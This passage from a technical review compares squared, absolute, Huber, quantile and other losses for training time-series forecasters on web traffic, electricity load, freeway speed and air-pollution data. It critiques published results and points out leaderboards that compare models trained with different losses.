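On the busiest pages, squared loss gave an RMSE eight to nine times as high as the other losses did. A page with 100,000 views a month averages 134 an hour, so an RMSE of 1,163 is more than eight times the average hourly traffic of even the busiest page in the group.

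No linear forecaster with the same inputs can have a lower RMSE on the training data than the least-squares fit. The gap in test RMSE must therefore come from differences between the training and test weeks.

For example, suppose a forecaster predicts the next hour's page views by multiplying the last hour's by a weight w. In 1,000 training examples, a page gets 100 views in both hours. In one more example, a news story lifts a page from 1,000 views to 10,000. Least squares gives w = 1.82, although w = 1 fits the other 1,000 examples exactly. If the page then stays at 10,000 views an hour, the forecast is about 18,200. Absolute loss gives w = 1 and a forecast of 10,000.

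Squared loss did much better on the quietest pages, where it had a lower RMSE than absolute or quantile loss. These pages average at most 1.3 views an hour, and the median of such small counts can be far below the mean. Huber loss did slightly better than squared loss on these pages.

The MAPE figures deserve less attention because all fifteen, across the five losses and three groups, are above 100%. A forecast of zero views every hour would have a lower MAPE than any model Chen and colleagues fitted.

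The exponent p of the lp loss made little difference. Using 1/3 or 2/3 instead of 1/2 changed the RMSE on the busiest pages by less than 1.

### Electricity, traffic, air quality and weather

Chen and colleagues also fitted the five models to four established datasets. The weather data come from a public archive, not from the Max Planck station that supplied the data for the usual "Weather" benchmark.

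| Loss | Electricity, MAPE | Electricity, RMSE | Traffic, MAPE | Traffic, RMSE | Air quality, MAPE | Air quality, RMSE | Weather, MAPE | Weather, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 9.5% | 230.76 | 37.7% | 0.0168 | 15.6% | 11.35 | 58.9% | 4.079 |
| Absolute | 8.3% | 220.22 | 30.8% | 0.0179 | 12.4% | 10.64 | 45.0% | 4.253 |
| Huber | 8.3% | 220.34 | 32.8% | 0.0175 | 13.3% | 10.63 | 45.1% | 4.108 |
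| Quantile | 8.8% | 236.87 | 29.0% | 0.0167 | 14.1% | 11.26 | 40.6% | 4.541 |
| lp | 8.3% | 222.56 | 37.7% | 0.0168 | 14.0% | 10.64 | 47.4% | 4.087 |

Compared with squared loss, absolute loss lowered both RMSE and MAPE on electricity and air quality, with RMSE falling by 5% and 6% respectively. On traffic and weather, it lowered MAPE by about a fifth but raised RMSE by 7% and 4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that alternatives to squared loss offer meaningful improvements on most datasets. This is true of MAPE, but squared loss had the best RMSE on weather and was within 0.0001 of the best on traffic.

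MAPE favours low forecasts, so it gives an advantage to quantile levels below one half. Tuning on the Wikipedia data gave τ = 0.3, and under normal noise the 0.3 quantile is about half a standard deviation below the median. Absolute loss corresponds to τ = 0.5, so comparing the two rows shows the effect of the level. On weather, quantile loss had the lowest MAPE and the highest RMSE, as expected if its forecasts were too low. On electricity, it did worse than absolute loss on both metrics. It had the lowest value of both metrics only on traffic.

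The lp and squared rows are identical for traffic, probably because the smoothing constant ε in the iterative reweighting starts at 100 and shrinks slowly. Chen and colleagues allow at most 20 iterations for Huber loss. If the same limit applies to lp loss, ε is still about 36 at the end, and it would take about 250 iterations to become as small as a typical squared residual on this dataset. With ε at 36, even a residual of 1, the largest plausible for freeway occupancy, gets a weight only 2% below that of a perfect forecast. Weights this close to equal make the method almost the same as ordinary least squares, so the traffic result is not evidence about lp loss.

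Chen and colleagues must have used a much smaller Huber threshold for traffic than the δ = 1 used for Wikipedia. With δ = 1, Huber loss would also have matched squared loss on traffic, but its results lie between those of squared and absolute loss on both metrics.

There is no variation between random seeds to report, because the squared, absolute, Huber and quantile losses are convex for a linear model. But each result comes from a single train/test split, so it is unclear how much of a 4% or 5% difference would carry over to another period.

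### From squared to absolute loss in neural forecasters

In *CMamba*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained five neural forecasters with squared loss and with absolute loss. Their own model, CMamba, is a state space network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. The others were the convolutional ModernTCN, the transformers iTransformer and PatchTST, and TimeMixer, which consists mainly of linear layers. The input window was 96 steps, and the scores are averages over three runs and four horizons (96, 192, 336 and 720 steps).

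The table averages the percentage changes for the five backbones when absolute loss replaced squared loss.

| Dataset | Change in MSE | Change in MAE | Backbones with lower MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | −1.4% | −2.4% | 5 of 5 |
| ETTh2 | −2.8% | −2.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Electricity | 0.0% | −2.1% | 3 of 5 |
| Weather | −1.1% | −3.4% | 4 of 5 |

Zeng and colleagues count improvements in 37 of 40 comparisons, but one of the 37, TimeMixer's MSE on Weather, is a tie to three decimals. Results were worse in the other three comparisons, all on Electricity. ModernTCN got worse on both metrics there, and its MSE rose from 0.197 to 0.211.

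The squared-loss scores for iTransformer and PatchTST are the same as in the paper's main results, where Zeng and colleagues reused most of the baseline figures from an earlier publication. The two losses may therefore have been tested under slightly different conditions for these two models. PatchTST also shows the largest improvements in MSE, 6% on ETTh2 and 5% on Electricity. For CMamba, ModernTCN and TimeMixer, which Zeng and colleagues trained themselves, the average reduction is only 0.6% in MSE and 2.1% in MAE.

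Many individual changes are also small compared with the variation between runs. For CMamba at single horizons, the standard deviation of the MSE across seeds was up to 0.005, and most of the MSE improvements were between 0.002 and 0.005, so the pattern across backbones is more convincing than any single result.

One explanation Zeng and colleagues suggest is that squared loss has very small gradients when errors are small, so the network can't easily escape local minima. This can't fully explain the result, because they train with Adam, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradients. Their other explanation, robustness to outliers, is more plausible. A third possible explanation is that absolute loss gives less extra weight than squared loss to windows with a large spread, because CMamba rescales each window and converts the forecast back before computing the loss.

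In *RI-Loss*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with different backbones. On ETTh2, absolute loss had the lower MSE, averaged over five runs, in all 20 combinations of backbone and horizon. The table averages their results over the four horizons.

| Backbone | MSE, squared loss | MSE, absolute loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 4.173 | 3.309 | −20.7% |
| Autoformer | 0.445 | 0.412 | −7.3% |
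| DLinear | 0.454 | 0.412 | −9.3% |
| iTransformer | 0.384 | 0.381 | −0.8% |
| RAFT | 0.385 | 0.379 | −1.6% |

The backbones that did worst with squared loss gained the most. Informer's squared errors average more than three times the variance of the training data, so it forecasts badly with either loss. iTransformer's error fell by 0.8%, close to the 1.0% that Zeng and colleagues found for the same backbone and dataset. The benefit is not specific to deep networks, since the MSE of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, fell by 15% at the longest horizon, from 0.696 to 0.590.

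Wang and colleagues report that absolute loss did better than squared loss on ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather. They attribute this to squared loss amplifying noise, which makes the network overfit.

### Four losses on one network

A test by Li, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Mlinear*, includes Huber loss as well. MLinear combines linear forecasters for individual channels with one that all channels share. Li and colleagues trained it with squared, Huber and absolute loss, and with their own "M-Loss", which is simply the sum of Huber and absolute loss. These are the scores at a horizon of 336 steps:

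| Dataset | Metric | Squared | Huber | Absolute | Huber plus absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | MSE | 0.418 | 0.417 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| ETTh1 | MAE | 0.429 | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| ETTh2 | MSE | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
| ETTh2 | MAE | 0.395 | 0.385 | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| ETTm1 | MSE | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.369 |
| ETTm1 | MAE | 0.383 | 0.379 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| ETTm2 | MSE | 0.273 | 0.262 | 0.274 | 0.272 |
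| ETTm2 | MAE | 0.326 | 0.316 | 0.319 | 0.320 |

Squared loss had the highest MAE on every dataset, but no single loss was best on MSE. The results on ETTm1 fit the theory most closely. MSE rose and MAE fell from squared to Huber to absolute loss, as expected if the main effect is to move the forecast from the mean towards the median. Squared loss had a lower MSE than absolute loss at all four horizons, by 0.002 to 0.008.

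On ETTh2, absolute loss was best on both metrics, which suggests that the network estimated its forecasts more accurately. On ETTm2, Huber loss was best on both metrics, and squared and absolute loss had almost the same MSE. On ETTh1, the MSE differences are too small to interpret.

M-Loss never has the lowest MSE or MAE outright in the table, so these scores give little reason to prefer the sum to either of its parts, although Li and colleagues recommend M-Loss. They don't report the number of training runs, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

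*CMamba* and *Mlinear* report reductions in MSE of mostly no more than a few per cent, similar to the gain of about 2% from Huber loss in the foundation model Time-MoE.

### A second network trained on residuals

*One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (Biswas, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most one-sided result in favor of Huber loss. Biswas and colleagues train an iTransformer with squared loss, then train a second one to predict the first one's errors. They subtract a scaled-down version of the predicted error from the first model's forecast. They report that the second network never did worse with Huber loss than with squared loss, although the two sometimes tied.

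The gap was modest on the ETT datasets and much larger on Electricity and Weather. However, it was measured in original units, and standardising the data would reportedly hide it completely. In those units, a few customers with very high consumption can account for most of the error on Electricity, so the large gap there may not reflect results for the typical customer.

The test's forecasting targets are also unusual, because they are what remains after a trained network has removed most of the predictable pattern, and they often change sign. Huber loss could suit these noisy targets without being better for training the first network, for which Biswas and colleagues kept squared loss.

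The size of the reported improvement is a bigger reason for caution. On Weather, iTransformer alone has an MSE of 0.174 at 96 steps and 0.358 at 720, but with the second network the reported MSE is 0.026 at both horizons. Forecasts up to five days ahead would then be as accurate as forecasts up to 16 hours ahead, which is hard to believe. On Electricity, the MSE at 96 steps falls from 0.148 to 0.017. The pipeline converts both forecasts to original units, combines them and standardises the result again before scoring, and a mistake in that last step could shrink all the errors. If so, the ranking of the two losses might still be correct, but the result needs an independent check.

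### Unequal losses on leaderboards

Benchmark tables usually compare a new model with published scores for older ones. If the new model was trained with absolute loss and the older ones with squared loss, the table compares the losses as well as the models.

The gamma distribution from the earlier example, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, shows how large the effect can be. If two forecasters have learned this distribution exactly, one that forecasts the mean has an expected MAE of 1.083 and an expected MSE of 2.00, while one that forecasts the median has an expected MAE of 1.052 and an expected MSE of 2.10. The second forecaster's MAE is 3% lower, which would look like a respectable improvement on a leaderboard, but the difference comes only from forecasting the median instead of the mean.

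In its main results, CMamba uses absolute loss and ranks first in 13 of 14 comparisons with ten older models. At least four of those models, including the strongest on most datasets, used squared loss. Zeng and colleagues also report scores for CMamba trained with squared loss on four of the datasets, so readers can redo that part of the ranking.

| Dataset | Metric | CMamba, absolute | CMamba, squared | Best older model |
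|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | MSE | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| ETTm2 | MAE | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.322 |
| ETTh2 | MSE | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.374 |
| ETTh2 | MAE | 0.391 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| Electricity | MSE | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| Electricity | MAE | 0.258 | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| Weather | MSE | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Weather | MAE | 0.259 | 0.270 | 0.271 |

CMamba wins all eight comparisons when trained with absolute loss, but with squared loss it wins three, ties two and loses three. The architecture seems to help on Electricity, but CMamba's lead on ETTm2 and ETTh2 comes entirely from the loss.

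Training every model with absolute loss also changes their ranking. PatchTST then has the lowest MSE on ETTh2, at 0.363, and ModernTCN has the lowest on Weather, at 0.236. CMamba still leads on Electricity and ETTm2.

CMamba loses only one comparison, on Traffic, where its MSE is higher than iTransformer's (0.444 against 0.428) but its MAE is lower (0.265 against 0.282). Zeng and colleagues also tested a version of CMamba without its two main innovations. On Traffic, that version's MAE was 0.264, still well below iTransformer's, but its MSE was 12% higher than iTransformer's. A reader who saw only the MAE would credit the new architecture with an advantage that the stripped-down version also has.

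The lowest MSE and the lowest MAE rarely seem to go to different models when the models share a loss. Among the ten older models, the one with the lowest MSE also had the lowest MAE on all seven datasets. So when a new model leads on MAE but not on MSE, its training loss is worth checking.

MLinear's comparison with PatchTST has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained MLinear with M-Loss but took PatchTST's scores from its original paper, which used squared loss. On ETTh2, with a 336-step window for both models, MLinear had the lower MAE at three of four horizons, but with squared loss its MAE would have been higher than PatchTST's at all four.

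The simplest remedy is to train every model in a comparison with the same loss. But the best loss may differ between architectures, as ModernTCN's results on Electricity suggest, so it is fairer to train each model with both losses and report all the scores. This doubles the computation, though researchers could train only the few strongest baselines with both.

### Losses that ignore the shape of the forecast

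All five losses score each future step separately and add up the results, so shuffling the steps of a forecast and its outcome in the same way doesn't change the total. Wang and colleagues criticise squared loss for this, because it ignores how the values at neighbouring steps depend on each other. The same criticism applies to absolute, Huber, quantile and lp loss.

Suppose demand surges by 10 megawatts at 8 a.m. and is otherwise flat. One forecast has a surge of the right size at 9 a.m., and another has no surge.

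| Loss | Surge one hour late | No surge |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 200 | 100 |
| Absolute | 20 | 10 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| lp, p = 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

Every loss is lower for the flat forecast than for the forecast with the late surge, because the late surge counts as two errors, one when the surge happens and one when it was predicted. An operator who wants to know that a surge is coming would probably prefer the forecast with the late surge.

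A flat or smoothed forecast can still be useful, however. If the surge is equally likely at 8 and 9 a.m., the mean forecast is 5 megawatts in each hour. No actual morning looks like that, but it is the right forecast for a supplier who buys energy for each hour. Someone who wants to see what a realistic morning looks like needs several simulated paths, which a single forecast can't provide, whatever loss is used to train it.

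A statistical version of the objection is that errors at neighbouring steps tend to be correlated, so a loss that used the correlation might estimate the same forecasts more accurately. For a linear forecaster with separate weights for each step, weighting the errors by their covariance across the horizon gives exactly the same fit as minimising the sum of squared errors, because every step uses the same input window. Neural networks share weights between steps, so accounting for the correlation could help them.

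Wang and colleagues' alternative, RI-Loss, adds a term to squared loss:

squared loss + λ exp(−HSIC(residuals, noise))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other, and is zero if they are independent. The software draws the noise during training as random numbers between −1 and 1, and λ is 10. The idea is that a good forecaster leaves only noise in its residuals, so training should make the residuals resemble noise.

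It isn't clear that this term captures structure across the horizon. The random numbers have no order in time, so shuffling the residuals would leave the term's expected value unchanged, as it would for squared loss. The numbers are also unrelated to the data, so any dependence between them and the residuals within a batch is due to chance.

RI-Loss did better than squared loss in 133 of 160 tests, by Wang and colleagues' count. On ETTh2, it also had a lower MSE than absolute loss in 17 of 20 cases, but usually by very little. Absolute loss alone achieved 88% of RI-Loss's improvement over squared loss for Informer, 95% for Autoformer and 90% for DLinear. It achieved about two thirds of the improvement for RAFT and half for iTransformer, but for these two models the improvement was much smaller.

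When Wang and colleagues replaced HSIC with ordinary correlation as the dependence measure, DLinear did worse than with squared loss alone at all four horizons. RI-Loss also takes longer to compute. On Electricity, it raised the time per training step from 13.6 to 55.7 milliseconds for DLinear and from 50.2 to 63.7 milliseconds for iTransformer. Absolute loss takes no longer to compute than squared loss, so a new structural loss has to improve on absolute loss by enough to justify the extra time.

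## Electricity load, road traffic and air quality

In electricity, traffic and pollution data, some large residuals come from broken instruments, but many come from heatwaves, traffic jams and dust storms. People often need the forecast most during those events. A loss that lowers the average error can still make the forecast worse then, so it matters whether a study reports errors during these events separately.

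### Holidays, heatwaves and faulty meters

Robust losses are well suited to data affected by meter faults. In the RobustTSF experiments described earlier, models trained with absolute loss had about a quarter less error on Electricity than those trained with squared loss when 30% of the readings were missing.

A calendar input improves holiday forecasts more than any change of loss does. Suppose 10 of a year's 260 weekdays are public holidays with 20% less demand, and the network has no input that identifies them. Squared loss lowers the forecast for every weekday by about 0.8%, while absolute loss leaves it almost unchanged. Both forecasts are far too high on the holidays. Once the network has the calendar, holidays have their own conditional distribution, and the network can learn it with either loss, though from few examples.

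Heatwaves matter because the grid operator must keep enough power stations running. A correct median forecast is too low about half the time, so an operator who scheduled exactly that much generation would often be short. The forecast can also miss the daily peak completely. Suppose demand on hot days reaches 1,200 megawatts in one of the three hours after 4 p.m., each equally likely, and is 1,000 in the other two. Minimizing absolute loss gives a forecast of 1,000 for all three hours, and minimizing squared loss gives 1,067, although demand peaks at 1,200 on every hot day.

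Quantile loss at τ = 0.9 gives a forecast of 1,200 for each hour, which is the right capacity to keep ready if nobody knows when the peak will come. An operator who needs only the size of the peak could instead train a network on the daily maximum. In this example the maximum is always 1,200, so every loss would give that forecast.

### Six losses on one city's load

*Pinball-Huber boosted extreme learning machine regression* (Yang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares six losses on electricity load in Taixing, eastern China. The series has 1,175 roughly daily values from May 2018 to August 2021, and the last fifth were used for testing. The model is an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights keep their random starting values, and only the output weights are fitted, by iteratively reweighted least squares. The study therefore doesn't test how the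 losses perform under gradient descent.

The paper's own loss, Pinball-Huber, multiplies Huber loss by τ when the forecast is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. It is a version of the asymmetric Huber loss described earlier, with the same threshold on both sides. The comparison also includes biweight loss, which levels off at large residuals. The table gives the test RMSE.

| Loss | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
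|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 157.7 | 183.4 | 214.6 | 216.9 |
| Absolute | 330.0 | 269.6 | 316.9 | 331.7 |
| Huber | 330.4 | 285.0 | 330.6 | 332.1 |
| Log-cosh | 318.0 | 192.2 | 331.5 | 296.2 |
| Biweight | 112.5 | 186.2 | 208.3 | 221.9 |
| Pinball-Huber | 96.9 | 167.3 | 316.9 | 222.3 |

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Pinball-Huber gave the best forecasts at one and three steps. Its RMSE was 48% higher than that of squared loss at five steps and slightly higher at seven, although the paper concludes that Pinball-Huber was best at single and multiple steps.

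For the five-step result, cross-validation chose τ = 0.5, which makes Pinball-Huber symmetric and exactly half of ordinary Huber loss. The MAE, RMSE and MAPE for Pinball-Huber match those for absolute loss to the last printed digit. Either the two fits were almost identical or someone copied a row by mistake.

The poor results for absolute and Huber loss probably have little to do with outliers. An RMSE of 330 is well above the standard deviation of the test data, 228, which suggests that the fit itself went wrong. One possible cause is the model's penalty on large output weights. Absolute loss grows more slowly than squared loss as errors increase, so the same penalty can shrink the weights much more.

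In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose the hidden layer. The one-step RMSE under absolute loss fell from 330 to 98, and the RMSEs for all six losses were between 84 and 114. Pinball-Huber beat the second-best loss at all four horizons, by 0.7% to 7%. This is better evidence for an asymmetric loss, but it comes from one city and one test period, and Pinball-Huber has two settings to tune.

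The Electricity results in the previous section are a better guide for networks trained by gradient descent. Across five backbones, switching from squared to absolute loss lowered MAE by about 2% and left the average MSE unchanged.

### Price spikes

Wholesale electricity prices can jump to many times their usual level when supply is tight, and buyers have to pay those prices. Suppose the price is $100 per megawatt-hour in 19 half-hours out of 20 and $1,000 in the other, and the network can't predict when the high price will occur. The median is $100 and the mean is $145. A retailer that budgets with the median will underestimate its costs by 31%, even though the median forecast is exactly right 95% of the time.

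Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, used Huber loss for two of the 15 models they tested on Singapore's electricity prices. Both are boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The two models ranked in the top three, ahead of neural networks with one to five hidden layers.

This is weak evidence for Huber loss. The other model in the top three, a linear model with curved terms, used squared loss. The 15 models also include no boosted trees trained with squared loss, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the loss rather than the trees.

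Cai and colleagues forecast the change in the logarithm of the daily average price, and the averaging also shrinks most spikes before the loss is computed. If the price is $2,000 for one half-hour and $100 for the rest of the day, the daily average is only about $140. However, they found that prices were more predictable when the market was volatile. If so, discounting large movements could discard some information that a forecaster should learn from.

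### Masked loss for failed traffic detectors

Many traffic forecasters are graph networks, which treat each road detector as a node and pass information between nodes along the roads. A failed detector often records zero. On a freeway where traffic normally moves at 60 miles per hour, that zero produces a residual of about −60.

Two influential graph networks, DCRNN (2018) and Graph WaveNet (2019), use masked absolute loss to exclude these readings. The calculation for each training batch has five steps:

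1. Give each target a mark of 0 if it equals the code for a missing reading, usually zero, and 1 otherwise.
2. Divide every mark by the average mark in the batch.
3. Compute the absolute residual for every target.
4. Multiply each absolute residual by its mark.
5. Average the results over all targets.

Suppose the targets are 60, 62, 0 and 58, where the 0 comes from a failed detector, and the forecasts are 61, 60, 59 and 59. The absolute residuals are 1, 2, 59 and 1, so the ordinary absolute loss is 15.75. The mask is 1, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so each valid residual gets a weight of 4/3. The masked loss is then 1.33, the average of the three valid residuals. Without this weighting, the loss would shrink whenever many detectors failed at once.

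Masking removes the influence of faulty readings completely but requires knowing which ones are faulty, whereas a robust loss limits their influence without that knowledge. If a random 10% of targets are false zeros, squared loss lowers a forecast of 60 miles per hour by 6 miles per hour, while absolute loss lowers it by about 0.14 standard deviations of the valid readings. Masking the zeros prevents the shift with either loss.

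Masking makes a larger difference when detectors fail for hours at a time. After a window full of zeros, the next recorded value is probably another zero, so absolute loss without a mask trains the network to forecast zero. With a mask, the loss includes only valid readings, and the network can learn to estimate the real speed from neighbouring detectors.

Masking won't catch a detector stuck at a plausible 45 miles per hour. It also discards real zeros, such as traffic at a standstill or, in data that count vehicles, an empty road at night. False zeros also stay in the input windows, where they can still distort the network's forecasts.

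The mask keeps traffic jams because they are valid readings. A developer who wants them to remain influential can combine masking, which removes the known faults, with squared loss, which penalises a missed jam heavily. Some later graph networks took a different approach, such as STSGCN (2020), which uses Huber loss.

### Sudden congestion

Xie and Mallick (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Loss Functions*, tested how the choice of loss affects congestion forecasts. They trained Graph WaveNet and a newer graph network, D2STGNN, with ten losses on two public datasets of freeway speeds. METR-LA covers 207 detectors in Los Angeles over four months, and PEMS-BAY covers 325 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area over six months.

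To score congestion separately, they first selected detectors whose speed histogram has two peaks, one for free-flowing traffic and one for jams. An algorithm then found the times when speed changed abruptly, and the congestion scores cover two five-minute steps on either side of each change. The scores therefore include the start and end of a jam but leave out the middle of a long one.

The table gives Graph WaveNet's results on METR-LA for forecasts one hour ahead, in miles per hour. The last column gives the value that 1% of errors exceed.

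| Loss | MAE, all | RMSE, all | MAE, congestion | RMSE, congestion | 99th percentile of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.53 | 7.37 | 9.14 | 14.62 | 36.4 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 3.58 | 7.39 | 9.03 | 14.35 | 36.2 |
| Quantile, three levels | 3.55 | 7.28 | 8.94 | 14.22 | 35.4 |
| Focal absolute | 3.60 | 7.22 | 8.82 | 13.93 | 35.0 |
| Squared | 3.85 | 7.07 | 8.73 | 13.10 | 31.8 |
| Gumbel | 3.85 | 7.03 | 8.71 | 13.06 | 31.3 |
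| Balanced squared | 4.19 | 7.14 | 8.67 | 12.70 | 30.4 |

Absolute loss had the lowest average error but the largest errors in congestion. Compared with squared loss, its overall MAE was 8% lower, but its congestion RMSE was 12% higher. Absolute loss had a lower overall MAE than squared loss in all 12 combinations of network, dataset and horizon, while squared loss had the lower congestion RMSE in 10 and the lower 99th-percentile error in 11. The exceptions all came from D2STGNN on PEMS-BAY, where traffic is less congested.

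Suppose there is a 70% chance that traffic keeps moving at 65 miles per hour and a 30% chance that it slows to 25. The median is 65 and the mean is 53. If traffic slows, the median forecast is wrong by 40 and the mean forecast by 28. If it doesn't, the median forecast is exactly right and the mean forecast is wrong by 12. The mean forecast is never exactly right, but its largest error is smaller.

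Huber loss behaved almost exactly like absolute loss, as expected if the residuals are in miles per hour, because δ = 1 is then well below the typical error. A threshold of 10 or 20 would have been a more interesting test, since the loss would then be quadratic for much of a slowdown and linear only for the most extreme residuals.

The focal version of absolute loss multiplies each absolute residual by a factor that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the residual grows, so a large error influences the forecast roughly twice as much as a small one. Compared with ordinary absolute loss, it lowered the congestion MAE in all six comparisons on METR-LA but in only two of six on PEMS-BAY. The overall MAE rose by 1% to 3% in every comparison. Xie and Mallick recommend focal absolute loss to people who care mainly about MAE, which seems reasonable for a congested network but less so for a quiet one.

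For people who care about MSE, they recommend Gumbel loss, which is squared loss with less weight on very small errors. With their settings, it is almost identical to squared loss for residuals above 2 miles per hour, and the two losses usually gave similar results. Balanced squared loss, which compares each forecast with the other targets in the batch to offset how rare slow traffic is, reduced the congestion RMSE further, but its overall MAE was 19% higher than that of absolute loss.

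Putting more emphasis on extremes does not always help. Kurtosis loss, another of the ten losses, adds a fourth-power term that grows very quickly for the worst examples in a batch. Models trained with it had a higher congestion RMSE than models trained with absolute loss in all 12 comparisons.

Xie and Mallick report one score per combination and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance. The gap between absolute and squared loss is much larger and appears with both networks.

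### Skewed pollution levels

Pollution concentrations can't fall below zero, but they can rise to many times their usual level in a dust storm or wildfire. Suppose that after a certain kind of input window, the level of PM2.5 (particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres) is 20 micrograms per cubic metre on nine days out of ten and 200 on the tenth.

| Loss | Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Error on a polluted day |
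|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 20 | 18 | 57 | 180 too low |
| Squared | 38 | 32 | 54 | 162 too low |
| Quantile, τ = 0.95 | 200 | 162 | 171 | 0 |

Training with absolute loss instead of squared loss almost halves the MAE but makes the error on polluted days 11% larger. The error on those days is large even with squared loss, because the input window contains no information about which days will be polluted.

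*Deep Particulate Matter Forecasting Model Using Correntropy-Induced Loss* (2021) compares squared loss with a bounded loss for forecasting PM10, which includes particles up to 10 micrometres. At 24 hours, the median forecast error was on the high side with squared loss, as expected when the mean lies above the median, and close to zero with the bounded loss. The bounded loss also had a 5.8% better RMSE, so it seems to have done more than lower the forecasts. With both losses, the forecasts drifted towards the average at longer horizons.

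Some developers choose squared loss to keep the peaks influential. *A Framework for Scalable Ambient Air Pollution Concentration Estimation* (2024), which estimates pollution levels instead of forecasting them, rejects absolute loss because high readings are of vital interest "even if they are potentially erroneous". It argues that a concentration of 10 is more than twice as harmful as one of 5.

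However, the same model predicts the logarithm of the concentration, which cancels much of the effect of that choice. On a log scale, predicting 50 when the true value is 100 gives the same loss as predicting 5 when it is 10. Squared loss then targets the mean of the logarithms, and exponentiating that mean gives the median concentration if the logarithms are symmetrically distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this median is 39% below the mean concentration.

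The transform matters even more for SynCast, a forecaster of particulate pollution in the Middle East and North Africa, described in *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (Abeysinghe, Munir and colleagues, 2025). SynCast is trained with Smooth L1, a rescaled form of Huber loss, on log concentrations between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the usual default of 1, this is just half the squared loss, as with freeway occupancy, and only the logarithm protects against extreme values.

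### Aurora and absolute loss

Aurora, Microsoft's foundation model for weather, pollution and ocean waves, is the most prominent pollution forecaster trained with absolute loss. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues pretrained the 1.3-billion-parameter model to minimise the mean absolute error six hours ahead, then fine-tuned it for air pollution (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). They compared its forecasts with those of the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), a European system that simulates atmospheric chemistry.

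Aurora had an equal or lower RMSE on 74% of targets over five days, and on 89% at three days, so training with absolute loss can still give a good RMSE. But these scores average over the whole globe, where most places have ordinary air quality on most days, so they don't show how well the model predicts peaks.

The evidence on peaks comes mainly from individual events, and it conflicts. Bodnar and colleagues report that Aurora predicted the severe Iraqi sandstorm of 13 June 2022 a day ahead, about as accurately as CAMS. Abeysinghe and colleagues mapped finer particles in the region on 12 and 13 June 2022 and found local spikes that SynCast predicted and Aurora did not. Both findings may be right, since a forecast can place a storm correctly and still underestimate its sharpest peaks. Each team also chose its own example, and SynCast had the advantage of being trained on that region.

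Even when Aurora underpredicts a pollution peak, the loss may not be the cause. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) explains that each of Aurora's pollution forecasts starts from CAMS data on the current state of the air. If a wildfire breaks out after the forecast starts, the network has little basis for predicting its smoke, whatever loss it was trained with.

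Forecasting systems that simulate the physics have no training loss, but they also miss peaks. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) notes that they tend to underestimate surface concentrations in the most severe smoke episodes, partly because estimates of emissions and smoke height are uncertain.

*Enabling joint chemical and meteorological data assimilation with an atmospheric foundation model* (2026) follows the approach of Aurora's developers and fine-tunes Aurora for atmospheric chemistry using absolute loss with a separate weight for each pollutant. The weights in effect divide every error by the error of assuming that nothing changes in six hours, which stops one pollutant from dominating the others. Within a single pollutant, a rare peak still has the same weight as an ordinary value.

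### Weights, generated detail and upper quantiles

*AirCast* weights the rare values themselves. Nedungadi, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *AirCast*, multiply the absolute loss for each value by

w = (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ)

where n is how often similar concentrations occur in the training data, and β is 0.8. On the Middle East and North Africa, 24 hours ahead, the weights lowered the RMSE for all three sizes of particle.

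| Pollutant | RMSE without weights | RMSE with weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM1 | 7.38 | 7.17 | −2.8% |
| PM2.5 | 10.05 | 9.63 | −4.2% |
| PM10 | 15.34 | 14.78 | −3.7% |

This is one of the better controlled recent tests, because only the weighting changed. Each figure comes from one training run, but the PM2.5 gain of 0.42 is well above the standard deviation of 0.11 that Nedungadi and colleagues found across five runs of their final model.

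Theory also predicts this gain. Absolute loss gives a forecast below the mean when pollution is skewed, and extra weight on high values raises the forecast, which should lower the RMSE. Squared loss might have achieved the same thing more simply, but Nedungadi and colleagues didn't include it in the experiment. They also didn't measure errors on polluted days separately, though they show a map on which forecasts of high concentrations look slightly better.

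The weights may have less effect than they appear to. If n is a raw count, a value gets a weight of 1 when it is the only one in its range, 0.30 when the range holds five values, and about 0.20 when it holds 20 or more. The training data contain roughly 13 million values for each pollutant, so nearly all of them would have the same weight, and only a few record readings would have a larger one.

Abeysinghe and colleagues state that SynCast's Smooth L1 stage doesn't address the extremes, and they tried to correct the peaks after training. A second network, a diffusion model, learns to turn random noise into realistic pollution maps, guided by the first forecast. For PM2.5, it reduced the average shortfall at high quantiles by 21% and improved a score for detecting the top 10% of values from 0.698 to 0.716. Overall RMSE fell by only 1%.

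However, the second stage runs only where the first forecast is already well above the region's normal level. It can therefore sharpen a peak that the first network predicted too weakly, but it cannot add a peak that the first network missed altogether.

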